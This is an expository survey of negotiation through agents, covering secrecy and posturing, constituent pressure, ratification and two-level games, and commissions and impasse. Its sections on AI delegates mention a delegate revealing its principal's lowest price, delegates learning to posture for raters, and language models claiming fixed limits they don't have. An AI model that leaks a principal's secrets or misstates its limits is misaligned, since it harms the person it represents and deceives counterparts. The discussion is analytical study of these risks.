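Closed doors also protect a disloyal agent. He can accept $302,000 as a favour to the couple's agent and tell the seller that the couple would go no higher. She knows the price but cannot check his story. A principal can guard against this by watching the negotiation, but the agent may then try too hard to look loyal.

Privacy can also harm people whom neither negotiator represents. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the rules have governments try to settle in private consultations. It accepts evidence that governments settle more readily in private, but argues that privacy also lets them make deals at other countries' expense.

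Opening a meeting doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see the real bargaining either. *Negotiating with your mouth full* studies three decades of talks in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate. It argues that negotiators have reason to move sensitive subjects to less visible settings as formal meetings open to the public, and its new data cover their use of informal breaks. The public could then see negotiators posturing in open meetings but learn little about the bargaining.

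The United States Congress went through a change of this kind in the 1970s. *Legislators as Negotiators* (King and Zeckhauser, 1999) describes it as bargaining "in a bubble". Before 1970, Congress did not record most votes, and citizens could not find out how their representatives had voted in committee. By the end of the decade, it had opened all committee hearings and votes, including those of the conference committees that reconcile House and Senate bills. Supporters hoped that openness would educate the public and help voters decide whom to reward or punish.

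King and Zeckhauser think it also encouraged speeches for the cameras. The Senate sat for an average of 6.6 hours a day in the ten years before it allowed television cameras on the floor, and 7.3 hours in the ten years after. Many other things changed over those two decades, so this is only a hint. They worry more about the deals legislators no longer make. Passing a law often requires an alliance between people whose supporters dislike each other, and being seen to compromise with the wrong person is dangerous.

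The people watching may also differ from the constituency as a whole. King and Zeckhauser draw on John Gilmour's argument that the voters who follow political negotiations most closely are ideologically committed and especially hostile to compromise. A legislator who bargains to please them may disappoint the many constituents who would have preferred a deal but weren't paying attention. Negotiators can also gain by making the other side look bad. In a 1995 model by Tim Groseclose, party leaders take positions more extreme than their own party's median to embarrass the leaders of the other party.

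However, voters don't always push legislators towards stalemate. Before an election, news coverage concentrates on recent victories and defeats, and legislators want something to show for their work. King and Zeckhauser observe that legislators become much more willing to strike bargains in the final days of a session. Openness also makes representatives more faithful to their constituents' immediate wishes. In a 1992 experiment by Lee Sigelman and colleagues, people said they wanted lawmakers to look after long-term concerns, but when they voted in a simulation, they rewarded lawmakers who did whatever constituents wanted at the time. A legislator who knows this has good reason to follow constituents' wishes in public.

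### Reading an AI delegate's messages

An AI delegate usually negotiates in writing, so its principal can easily read every message. But several of the harms described above arise only when the agent cares how it looks. In the house example, the agent demanded $320,000 because the seller's good opinion was worth $300 to him. A delegate that doesn't value her opinion should ask for $312,000 whether or not she is reading. It should also have no reason to pay for revenge after an insult, as Brown's participants did.

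Training could bring these habits back, since a model may have learned to link an audience with standing firm, just as it may link a boss with bargaining hard. Researchers can check for this by varying whether the user is present. Developers could create a problem that is harder to notice if they trained a delegate on people's ratings of its negotiations. Raters who can't tell what the counterpart would have accepted may rate tough-sounding transcripts highly. The ratings would then reward posturing, much as the seller's approval rewarded it in her agent, and the delegate might posture even when nobody was reading.

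Other harms come from the people involved and would remain even if the delegate didn't care about its image. The seller has her own face to save, and if she reads the couple's remark about her dated kitchen as it arrives, she may be irritated enough to order the delegate to hold out for $320,000. A principal who follows every message loses some of the emotional distance that an agent provides. She also makes it harder for the delegate to stall by saying it has to ask her, because the couple may know she is there.

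A human counterpart may also behave differently if he knows that someone is reading or keeping the messages. He may hesitate to make a tentative offer that could embarrass him later, or he may start writing for the seller instead of the delegate. If his own principal is reading too, he still has all the usual human reasons to posture.

Despite these costs, reading the messages lets a principal catch a disloyal or careless delegate, such as the one that revealed the car owner's lowest price in Li and Shi's example. If the owner reads them only after the talks, she can refuse the deal, but the buyer still knows her lowest price. Even if she reads them live, she will be too late unless the software holds each message until she approves it.

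## Conflict between negotiators and their own side

A union negotiator who thinks 4 per cent is the best pay rise available has to persuade management to offer it and the members, who may be hoping for 8 per cent, to accept it. The talks with the members can be harder, because she works for them and they can replace her.

### Bargaining in two directions

In their 1965 book *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*, Richard Walton and Robert McKersie named these internal talks "intraorganizational bargaining", in which the people on one side work out among themselves what to ask for and what to settle for. Walton and McKersie treated it as one of four parts of labour negotiations, along with distributive bargaining, integrative bargaining and attitudinal structuring (shaping how the two sides feel about each other).

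Members may disagree with one another, but the negotiator also faces her own conflict. Druckman's *Boundary Roles* describes her as pulled between what the opponent expects and what her own party expects. She therefore has to watch the opponent for signs of movement and her own side for signs of what it wants. Druckman's 1977 article *Boundary role conflict* treats these as two models of the same person, the negotiator as bargainer and as representative.

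Walton and McKersie described several ways for a chief negotiator to close the gap between what members hope for and what she can get. Before their hopes become firm, she can keep early demands vague and discourage anyone from publicising a figure. Once talks start, she can argue with members directly or let them find out for themselves what they can get. A militant on the bargaining committee who hears management refuse 8 per cent for three weeks may accept 4 per cent without any argument from the negotiator. If the deal still disappoints, she can offer a reason for the shortfall, such as a bad year for the company. Or she can hide the shortfall by exaggerating what the union won or making it hard for members to compare the package with their original demands.

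Members may also have views on how their negotiator should behave. If they want her to be combative, she can let them hear her make a demand she knows is hopeless, but read it out so flatly that management understands she won't insist on it, which allows the talks to continue.

*Intraorganizational bargaining* reports an experiment that recorded this kind of internal talk. Participants simulated negotiations between teachers and a school board, and could speak freely with their own constituents and with the opposing negotiator. The degree of match between negotiators' goals and their constituents' goals affected the strategies negotiators used with constituents in caucus (one side's private meetings).

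### Suspicion and toughness

In 1976, the psychologist J. Stacy Adams described a cycle that can develop when the internal talks go badly. His model covers "boundary roles", jobs such as negotiating, selling and purchasing in which someone deals with outsiders on an organisation's behalf. For example, a union negotiator spends weeks with managers, gets to like some of them and sees the company's accounts. The members begin to doubt her loyalty, so they demand reports and send observers. She bargains harder to prove it. Management hardens its position, and the talks fail or produce a poor deal. The members take the result as evidence that they were right to suspect her, and watch her even more closely next time.

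The members in this example doubt her loyalty more than her skill. *Multiple Meanings of Trust in Negotiation Theory and Research*, a literature review, concludes that trust between negotiators and constituents usually means shared loyalty, while trust between opposing negotiators can mean several other things.

Experimenters tested parts of the cycle in the early 1970s. Organ's 1971 result on surveillance supports the claim that monitoring makes negotiators tougher. Frey and Adams (1972), Klimoski and Ash (1974), Haccoun and Klimoski (1975) and Wall (1975) examined trust. According to *Group Member Prototypicality and Intergroup Negotiation* (Van Kleef, Steinel and colleagues, 2006), negotiators in these experiments who felt distrusted by their constituents tended to make tougher demands and reach fewer agreements than those who felt trusted.

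That is decent support for the middle of the cycle. But comparing trusted with distrusted negotiators doesn't show that contact with outsiders causes the distrust, or that members respond to a poor deal by becoming more suspicious. Those links are plausible, but they would take months to develop in a real union, so an hour-long laboratory session is a poor way to test them.

Counterparts may also notice when a negotiator is closely controlled, and trust that negotiator less. *Free to Be Trusted* surveyed both sides of 119 relationships between buyers and suppliers, and found that suppliers' representatives trusted purchasing managers more when the managers' companies gave them more autonomy. A survey can't rule out that companies give more autonomy to managers who were already trustworthy. Still, a supplier has good reason to be wary of a manager's promises when the manager's boss may overrule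 the manager.

### Why a few hawks can outweigh many doves

Constituents rarely all want the same thing. Researchers call those who favour a competitive approach "hawkish" and those who favour a conciliatory one "dovish". If representatives followed the majority, one hawk among several doves would make little difference.

In *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues*, Steinel and colleagues (2009) had participants negotiate as sellers for groups that could include both hawkish and cooperative members. In three experiments, a hawkish minority was enough to make the representatives competitive, and they became more conciliatory only when every constituent favoured cooperation. This held whether the representatives cared mainly about their own gains or also about other people's.

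The hawkish minority had as much influence when representatives believed the group would decide by majority vote as when they believed the vote had to be unanimous. A single hawk can veto a deal under unanimity, but the doves can outvote the hawks under majority rule, so the hawks' influence didn't depend on being able to block a deal. Steinel and colleagues concluded that representatives give hawkish messages more weight. Perhaps representatives expect a hawk to object more strongly to a soft deal than a dove would to a hard one.

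Status matters too. Aaldering and De Dreu (2012), in *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, varied whether the majority was hawkish or dovish and whether the minority had high or low status. Their representatives negotiated over several issues and could gain by trading concessions. A dovish majority led to more integrative agreements, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. When the hawks had high status, the agreements were as poor as those reached for a hawkish majority. The weak effect of low-status hawks is a little surprising, since the hawks in the 2009 experiments didn't need high status to influence representatives. However, those experiments measured how one representative behaved without a real counterpart, and someone who starts out competitive may still find a good trade when talking to another person.

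### When dovish constituents do better

In an experiment described in Wall's *Intergroup Bargaining* (1977), the stance of the other side's constituent changed how participants bargained. The experimenter played everyone except the participant.

Aaldering and Ten Velden (2018), in *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes*, compared representatives of hawkish and dovish constituents in talks with room for trades. Representatives of doves exchanged more information, used fewer contentious tactics, reached an impasse less often, and made better agreements.

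Four experiments from 2021 tested whether this still holds when the doves' representative meets the hawks' representative. In the first two, pairs of students negotiated an employment contract, with one student representing a union and the other representing management. Each read messages supposedly sent by four constituents, either all hawkish or all dovish, and could win a €30 bonus if the constituents approved the deal. Every pair negotiated two versions of the contract. One was purely distributive. In the other, each side could get 810 points by trading across issues, compared with 645 by splitting every difference.

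In the first experiment, both members of a pair had the same kind of constituents. On the version with room for trades, 13 of the hawkish pairs failed to agree, compared with 4 of the dovish pairs. On the distributive version the figures were 17 and 10, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second experiment, each pair had one representative of hawks and one of doves, and the hawks' representatives came out ahead on both versions. The averages for the version with room for trades, with the union and management roles combined, were:

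| Own constituents | Counterpart's constituents dovish | Counterpart's constituents hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 673 | 576 |
| Hawkish | 764 | 634 |

A constituency scored higher by being hawkish whether the other side was hawkish or dovish, yet two hawkish constituencies did worse than two dovish ones, a pattern known as a prisoner's dilemma. The mixed pairs' joint outcome was 1,341 points, almost the same as the dovish pairs' 1,346, so the hawks gained by taking a larger share of about the same total. The comparison is rough because the matched and mixed pairs took part in separate experiments and the researchers scored every impasse as 495 points for each side. The hawks' advantage in the mixed pairs also narrowly missed statistical significance on this version (p = .053), though it was clear on the distributive one, at 651 points to 507.

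Students who expected to negotiate with the same person again did no better or worse in either experiment. In the third experiment, 284 people imagined being lawyers settling a patent dispute for a company. Some read that a successful settlement could lead to future business with the other company, and they made lower counteroffers, averaging 5.82 on a nine-step scale compared with 6.58 for the rest. A second meeting by itself may give a negotiator little reason to be generous, since it is also another chance to exploit the counterpart.

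The fourth experiment used the same dispute with 319 people. Some read that pleasing their clients would affect their pay and their firm's reputation, some read that it wouldn't, and some read nothing about it. The lowest fee they would accept averaged 4.19 among those told it would, 3.85 among those told it wouldn't, and 4.31 among those told nothing. The overall effect was just short of significance, and accountability had no effect on counteroffers, but the difference between the last two groups was significant. People seem to assume that a representative is accountable unless they are told otherwise.

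### Members on the edge of the group

A representative's position within the group can also affect how hard she bargains. Van Kleef and colleagues cite two experiments, from 1968 and 1972, which suggest that high-status representatives have more freedom to concede. A respected union official can recommend a 4 per cent pay rise that might get a newcomer called a traitor.

To test this, Van Kleef and colleagues gave 114 Australian students a fake personality test. It supposedly sorted them into two groups and showed whether each student was a typical member of their group or had only just qualified. Each student then represented their group in six rounds of bargaining with a computer, which they thought was the other group's representative. In each round they made a demand and could choose a message from a list of cooperative and competitive ones. Half thought that their group was watching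 on screen and that they could explain themselves afterwards.

When the group was watching, the marginal members sent more competitive messages and fewer cooperative ones than the typical members did. In private, there was no significant difference. Despite their tougher messages, the marginal members demanded about the same as everyone else.

A second experiment, with 110 students who all expected their group to watch, varied how attractive the group was. Some learned that their group had scored well above average for creativity, and others that it had scored well below. Marginal members again sent more competitive messages, an average of 1.94 compared with 1.10 for typical members. This time they also made higher demands, but only if the group was attractive. Van Kleef and colleagues suggest that a tough message is a low-risk way to impress the group, whereas a tough demand can cause an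 impasse, which people risk only to win acceptance from a group they want to belong to. They didn't measure these motives directly, but the effect of being watched makes the explanation fairly convincing.

Insecure representatives aren't always tougher, though. Steinel and colleagues (2010), in *How intragroup dynamics affect behavior in intergroup conflict*, told 107 representatives whether their group's norm was to cooperate or to compete. Typical members cooperated more when the norm was cooperation. Marginal members followed the norm only if they had a strong need to belong. An insecure representative who wants acceptance therefore seems to do whatever the group approves of. This usually means being tough, because representatives usually assume their constituents want toughness.

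### How constituents judge their representatives

Constituents could weaken these pressures by rewarding good results however the representative obtained them, but *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation* suggests that they often don't. Its first study used an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Constituents rated representatives more highly, and were more likely to rehire them, when their offers matched what the constituents had expected, whatever the outcome. Further studies found that constituents did not learn to correct for this bias, and that it appeared whether offers were above or below what they expected.

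A representative may therefore be wrong to assume that toughness always pleases constituents. If the house seller expects her agent to open at $315,000, he may lose her approval by opening at either $330,000 or $305,000. This also gives the agent a selfish reason to manage expectations in the way Walton and McKersie described, since he can raise her rating of him by changing what she expects before he makes any offer.

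An ultimatum game has only one offer, so it can't show how members would judge months of concessions. *Leader choice* notes that research on negotiation between groups has focused on the representatives, and that researchers know little about when members will support a leader who wants to negotiate.

### An AI delegate with principals to satisfy

An AI delegate breaks Adams's cycle at only one point. A principal can still suspect it of siding with the counterpart, as Li and Shi's car owner had reason to, and watch it more closely. But the delegate has no membership to lose and no friends in the union, so her suspicion shouldn't make it want to prove its loyalty. If a sentence in the prompt such as "the owner is not sure she can trust you" made it bargain harder, it would probably be copying what distrusted people do. A principal who no longer trusts her delegate can still complete the cycle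 herself by telling it to hold out for more.

Conflicting instructions would remain a problem too. Suppose the couple buying the house share a delegate. He tells it to push for the lowest possible price, and she tells it not to lose the house. A human agent would probably give his message more weight. A language model might do the same, or it might follow whichever message came last or sounded more definite. The couple could state a rule, such as that she decides if they disagree, but the 2009 experiments suggest that a decision rule may not stop a representative from listening mainly to the hawk. Developers could test for this by varying the mix of hawkish and dovish instructions while keeping the rule the same.

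It may be harder to get an AI delegate than a human agent to tell a principal that her hopes are unrealistic. An estate agent has a financial reason to talk a seller down from $340,000, because he earns nothing if the house doesn't sell, although he may wait until she has signed with him. A delegate has no such reason, and if training has left it inclined to defer to whoever is speaking, it may accept her figure and then spend weeks turning down good offers. The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* couldn't have raised the matter with their principals once bargaining began. If a delegate could return to the seller after three refusals and show her what buyers had offered, it would be doing what Walton and McKersie's union negotiator does by bringing a militant into the room.

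## When a deal must be ratified

A union negotiator may agree a 4 per cent rise with management, but in many unions the members still have to vote on it. Governments often need a legislature to approve a treaty, and lawyers need their clients' consent to settle. The need for ratification means a negotiator can't promise that her own side will accept what she has agreed, but the economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s that it can also get her better terms.

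### How tied hands can help

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. If many prices would suit both buyer and seller, each would rather concede a little than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other. A buyer's claim that he won't pay more is therefore hard to believe, so Schelling suggests that the buyer make it true.

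Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house, she does best to accept $16,000.

People rarely make such bets, but a buyer who is acting for somebody else may have the same advantage without betting. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. The agent can't exceed his instructions, and the seller can't ask the board to change them. American diplomats are in a similar position if Congress has set their limits by law and clearly won't reconvene in time to revise them.

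Negotiators can also deliberately limit their own freedom to compromise. Schelling described union officials who plan to insist on $2, expect management to offer $1.60, and persuade the members that anyone who settles for much less than $2 is incompetent. Management then faces a strike that the officials cannot prevent. This tactic raises members' hopes, so an official who has used it will later find it much harder to use the methods Walton and McKersie described for lowering them.

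The agent with the absent board has a structural constraint, and he would refuse to pay $17,000 even if he had nothing to lose personally. The union officials' fear for their positions is an own-stake effect. The advantage Schelling saw in letting an insurance company handle a claim after a car accident is also an own-stake effect. The company's threat to go to court is more believable than the driver's because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims.

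In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it constantly in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He is more cautious in his essay, where he concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators have bound themselves on purpose.

### Putnam's two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy in general as a "two-level game", in which a deal negotiated abroad must also be ratified at home. A national leader faces foreign leaders across one table, and legislators, interest groups and advisers around another. A move that makes sense at one table may be disastrous at the other, but the leader has to make the same move at both. Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator in the 1970s, estimated that he spent as much time negotiating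 with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

Putnam called the set of deals a side's constituents would approve its "win-set". Constituents can only vote yes or no, because any amendment would reopen talks with the other side. They therefore compare the deal with having no deal, even if they would have preferred a different one. Putnam also counted informal approval as ratification. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that it will cut spending and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed even if nobody voted.

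A small win-set can help a negotiator or ruin the talks. Suppose sides A and B have 100 points to divide. A's negotiator would accept as little as 30, and B would give A at most 60. If they settle in the middle of that range, A gets 45. Now suppose A's members will ratify only 45 or more. The range shrinks to between 45 and 60, and its midpoint rises to 52.5. A gains 7.5 points because its negotiator has less freedom. But if the members demand 65, B will refuse, and both sides lose a deal that their negotiators could have made.

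Putnam found examples of both outcomes. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal Treaty, its Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, and one capital or the other rejected each for domestic reasons.

The size of a win-set depends partly on how much constituents would suffer without a deal. Putnam suggests that workers in two-income households should be readier to strike than sole breadwinners. The size also depends on what constituents disagree about. If all union members want higher pay and differ only in how readily they would strike for it, those most willing to strike reduce the number of deals that can pass. But disagreement over what to ask for can increase that number, which can make a divided side easier to reach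 agreement with than a united one. Suppose 45 per cent of members would accept a contract with better pensions but would strike over one with higher pay, another 45 per cent have the opposite view, and the remaining 10 per cent would accept either. Each contract would then pass with 55 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent would instead accept only the pension contract, the pay contract would fail.

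### When the limit fails to help

A's 7.5-point gain depends on both negotiators settling at the midpoint. A's members would have approved 45 anyway, so B could reasonably ask why their limit should change anything. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that most formal models give ratifiers a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In these models, ratification matters only if the members would reject the deal the negotiators would otherwise make. A limit of 45 would then leave A with 45, and a limit of 50 would raise its share only to 50.

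B also has to know the limit. Suppose B's negotiator can make one final offer and thinks A's members are equally likely to require 45 or 58. Offering 58 would certainly succeed but leave her only 2 points better off than no deal. Offering 45 would leave her 15 points better off half the time, or 7.5 on average, so she offers 45. If the members require 58, they refuse, although B would still have gained from a deal at 58.

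But uncertainty can also favour A. If B's negotiator thinks the members require either 45 or 50, offering 50 guarantees her 10 points, more than the 7.5 she would expect from offering 45. Members who would have settled for 45 then get 50. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, found that in models by Iida, Mo and others, a side with a ratification constraint generally benefits when its counterpart only partly knows what the constraint is.

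The limit must also be hard to remove. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could offer the man who took the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it. He collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so she can threaten to sell at that price unless he agrees. Once he releases the buyer, the two sides are back where they started. Schelling concluded that a commitment of this kind mostly moves the bargaining to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede.

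B can also limit what its negotiator may accept. If A's members insist on at least 55 and B's refuse to let A have more than 50, the negotiators cannot agree, even though they could have reached a deal without those limits. Schelling recognised this danger, which is greatest when each side commits itself before hearing that the other has done so.

### Choosing the voting rule

A group can make its win-set smaller by requiring more than a simple majority. Suppose the lowest shares that A's members would individually accept are spread evenly between 30 and 60. A deal then needs to give A the following:

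| Votes needed to ratify | Lowest deal that passes | Midpoint, if B can concede 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 45 | 52.5 |
| Two-thirds | 50 | 55 |
| Nine-tenths | 57 | 58.5 |

The stricter rules look better for A as long as B can concede 60. If B can concede only 55, the nine-tenths rule blocks every deal, even though five in six members would have accepted 55. *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) shows the same tradeoff in a formal model, where a supermajority rule can win the group a larger share, but a minority may then reject a deal that would have benefited the group. Sethi and Yoo likewise found in *Group bargaining* that a group's share rises with the majority it requires. In their model, a stricter rule also reduces inequality within the group, presumably because the negotiators have to satisfy more of its members.

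Humphreys objects to the assumption that members simply compare an offer with their minimum. In many negotiations, talks resume after a rejection, so members may reject an acceptable deal because they expect a better one. When he allows for this, ratification helps the negotiator even if members would prefer every possible deal to continuing without one. The exceptions are extreme cases, in which negotiators are very impatient and what they are bargaining over is hard to divide.

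### Refusing to deliver and being unable to

Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a government signs a treaty and then breaks it because it benefits from cheating. If the government intended to keep its word but the legislature refused to ratify, the defection is involuntary. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports, but Congress declined to approve the change. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato similarly made a promise about textiles to President Nixon that he could not keep.

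The difference matters because the remedies differ. The prospect of future dealings discourages cheating, but it doesn't help a negotiator who has misjudged her own members. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, Germany promised to stimulate its economy and Jimmy Carter promised to let American oil prices rise. The other governments worried less about Carter's honesty than about whether he could overcome opposition at home. Carter kept his promise even though Germany had enacted its part more than six months before he acted on oil.

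Voluntary and involuntary defection can look the same from outside, and a negotiator who has changed her mind has an incentive to blame the voters. Involuntary defection requires some uncertainty, because if both negotiators knew exactly what would pass, they would never submit a deal that was going to fail.

### Evidence from diplomacy

The Panama and Bonn cases show that ratification can affect talks, but they can't show whether constrained negotiators usually get more. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies of negotiations over subjects such as arms, trade and human rights. According to Hug and König, these studies found hardly any general support for Putnam's simple hypothesis, perhaps because the effect depends so heavily on what each government and its ratifiers want.

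Hug and König's own study concerned the European Union's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. Governments had struggled to ratify the previous treaty, Maastricht, and wanted to avoid a repeat. Hug and König identified the party whose votes would decide ratification in each of the 15 national parliaments, and estimated its views from surveys of its supporters. The draft contained 79 issues, and the governments dropped about half of them. Hug and König conclude that the final treaty is easier to explain if you account for domestic ratifiers. All 15 countries ratified it, including Denmark, where 55 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum. In this case, the need for ratification seems to have led governments to attempt less together. That is good evidence that negotiators think ahead to the vote, but weaker evidence that being constrained by ratification helps them win concessions.

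Bailer and Schneider (2006), in *Nash versus Schelling?*, tested the claim about concessions more directly, using EU legislation. They compared the predictions of a standard bargaining model with those of versions that gave constrained governments extra power. The versions with constraints were not much more accurate than the standard model. The best of them combined institutional limits with ideological differences at home, while those that relied on ideology alone, or on whether governments made threats, did poorly. In one of their cases, Belgium and France, under pressure from their chocolate makers, delayed a law allowing vegetable fats other than cocoa butter in chocolate for many years, but they couldn't stop it.

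*Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025) argues that states don't tie their hands to make threats of war more convincing. They prefer to keep a way out, because a commitment that failed could drag them into a disastrous war. This suggests that negotiators may be reluctant to create such limits themselves when an impasse would be very damaging. It doesn't refute Schelling's account of ratification, since a president needs the Senate's consent to a treaty whether or not he finds it useful.

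### When union members vote no

In September 2024, Boeing's machinists voted by about 95 per cent to reject a contract with a 25 per cent pay rise over four years, although their union's negotiators had recommended it. They went on strike, and in October 64 per cent rejected a second offer of 35 per cent. In November, 59 per cent voted to accept a rise of 38 per cent. The negotiators had apparently misjudged the members badly, which makes the first vote a clear case of involuntary defection.

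It also fits Humphreys's account of members who reject a deal to reopen the talks, though here the members spent more than seven weeks on strike. A second refusal may gain much less than the first. In 2021, workers at the tractor maker John Deere voted down an immediate rise of 5 or 6 per cent, and the company raised its offer to 10 per cent. They narrowly rejected that offer too, then accepted a third with the same 10 per cent rise and modest changes to incentive pay.

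Both disputes became well known because the members refused, but union members ratify most tentative agreements. We therefore can't use these two cases to estimate how often refusing leaves members better off. We also can't measure the value of a ratification vote by comparing first and final offers, because management may start lower if it expects the members to reject its first offer.

### Language models with a veto

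*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) studied how AI representatives behave when a deal needs approval. One language model played three representatives, each instructed to get the most points for its own group. One of them chose the final offer, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff. Because the representatives voted themselves and had no absent principals, the experiments cover vetoes among negotiators but not ratification by constituents.

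The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in two versions of each of 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, each at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups. The veto protected the group that would have lost. But every game contained a compromise that would have left them all better off, and under unanimity the representatives missed it in 22 of 24 attempts.

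Ali then ran simpler games with a Qwen model, all of which required a unanimous vote. In one, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, who controlled the offer, instead proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The first had overlooked a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given its group 16 points more than the fallback.

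This was typical. In all 60 games, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, and the proposer knew it needed three yes votes. Even so, only 6 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. Ali compared two copies of the proposer in the same games, so differences between games can't explain the improvement of about 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59).

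Across both conditions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the losing group rejected all 83 that would have harmed it. Deals failed because the proposers mostly chose offers that could not pass, contrary to what two-level theory assumes about negotiators. Even the improvement with the counts only brought the proposers to about the level of chance, since half the plans benefited everyone. A proposer that always granted its colleague's request would have made a suitable offer every time.

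Payoffs in these games were fixed and visible, each proposer made only one final offer, and the same model played every part. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may be better at anticipating a veto. But an AI delegate could know the approval rule and still bring back a deal that has no chance of approval.

### An approval step for an AI delegate

A company has a ratification rule if it requires a person to approve every contract its AI delegate negotiates. The rule's most reliable benefit is that the person can block an unwanted deal. Under such a rule, Li and Shi's car owner, who wanted at least $12,000, could have refused the $11,500 sale. But the rule doesn't make the delegate better at finding deals she would accept, and a delegate that knows her wishes only roughly may waste everyone's time on deals she will reject.

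The need for ratification is less likely to strengthen the delegate's bargaining position by tying its hands. Suppose the delegate selling the house tells the couple that its owner will never approve less than $310,000. The couple can tell the delegate to ask her. Schelling's agent had a board that couldn't meet for months, but the seller can answer by phone in a minute. The limit then holds only if she refuses to lower it, and the couple can bargain with her through the delegate. They also have reason to doubt that the limit exists, since language models sometimes claim fixed limits they don't have.

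The seller might restore the missing delay through a negotiation platform that lets her set a minimum nobody can change before Friday and show the couple proof of it. But she could still phone them and agree to $305,000 herself, so the platform would have to bind her as well as the delegate. Larger principals, such as a company whose board meets once a quarter or a union that must hold a ballot, often have a real delay whether a person or a machine negotiates for them, and the counterpart can check the rules that create it.

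Quick approval can also lead buyers to make lower first offers. Boeing's machinists gave up weeks of pay to find out whether management would offer more, but a seller who refuses her delegate's first deal with a tap on a screen loses almost nothing as long as the buyers stay interested. Buyers who expect her to refuse will keep some money in reserve for a second round. She could discourage them from holding back by agreeing beforehand that a refusal ends the talks, provided they believe she would stick to it.

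## Whether agents cause impasse or settlement

An estate agent can lose a house seller a deal or help her reach one. His fee uses up part of the bargaining zone, he may misjudge her true limit, and a firm instruction may stop him from taking a price she would have accepted. But he also knows what similar houses sell for, and he won't lose his temper if buyers criticize the house. In experiments, agents mostly make impasse more likely, though part of that result probably comes from what the experiments leave out. Impasse is also sometimes the better outcome, because some deals would leave a party worse off than no deal.

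### What a commission does to the bargaining zone

The seller wants at least $300,000 and the couple will pay at most $320,000. If the agent takes 6 per cent of the price, the seller needs a price of $300,000 / 0.94, or about $319,149, to keep $300,000. This shrinks the bargaining zone from $20,000 to about $850. A flat fee of $2,000, due when the house sells, would leave a zone of $18,000. A commission above 6.25 per cent would eliminate the zone, because even a price of $320,000 would leave the seller with less than $300,000.

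This arithmetic assumes that she can avoid the fee by refusing the sale. If she owes the agent $2,000 whether or not the house sells, turning the couple down saves her nothing and the zone stays at $20,000. The commission also leaves the zone unchanged if her limit is another buyer's offer of $300,000 through the same agent, since she would pay 6 per cent either way. The commission matters most when her alternative is to keep the house or sell it privately.

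The two sides can recover some of the lost bargaining room. If the seller stays for three more months, she saves $6,000 and can accept a price of about $312,766, while the couple's limit drops by only $1,000 to $319,000. The range of prices both sides would accept then widens to more than $6,200. The agent can also accept a smaller commission. If the couple could pay only $315,000, then without the longer stay his full commission would prevent the sale, but he would rather have $15,000 than nothing.

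Agents do seem to give way like this. The third study in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, a 1992 article by Max Bazerman and four colleagues, found that agents earned a lower percentage commission on property sales when the bargaining zone was narrower. Fees may therefore block fewer deals than the arithmetic suggests, as long as the agent realises in time that his fee is the obstacle.

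### Higher prices and fewer sales

In that article's second study, agents raised both prices and impasse rates. The study also tested mediators, who help both sides reach a deal but represent neither. Mediators did not change the selling price, so adding a third person to the talks isn't enough to raise it.

It is tempting to conclude that agents bargain harder, but a commission could produce both results without any extra toughness. Imagine three sellers who each need $300,000 and three couples with different limits. Each pair settles halfway between the lowest price the seller can accept and the highest the couple will pay. With an agent, the seller pays a 6 per cent commission:

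| Couple's limit | Price without an agent | Price with an agent | What the seller keeps with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310,000 | $305,000 | No sale | None |
| $320,000 | $310,000 | $319,574 | $300,400 |
| $330,000 | $315,000 | $324,574 | $305,100 |

The average price rises from $310,000 to about $322,000, partly because the cheapest of the three sales fails and is no longer counted. The two remaining sellers each end up with almost $10,000 less than they would have without an agent. A higher selling price is therefore poor evidence that an agent has served the seller well.

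Yavas, Miceli and Sirmans (2001), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Impact of Intermediaries*, got similar results in bargaining over a single good. Adding an intermediary raised the price and made agreement less likely. Talks took longer but involved fewer rounds of offers. These effects appeared both when the intermediary was only a middleman and when he also supplied information about the range of buyers' and sellers' limits. But knowing that buyers' limits run from $290,000 to $330,000, for example, doesn't tell a seller what a particular buyer will pay, so the experiment doesn't rule out that more specific information would help.

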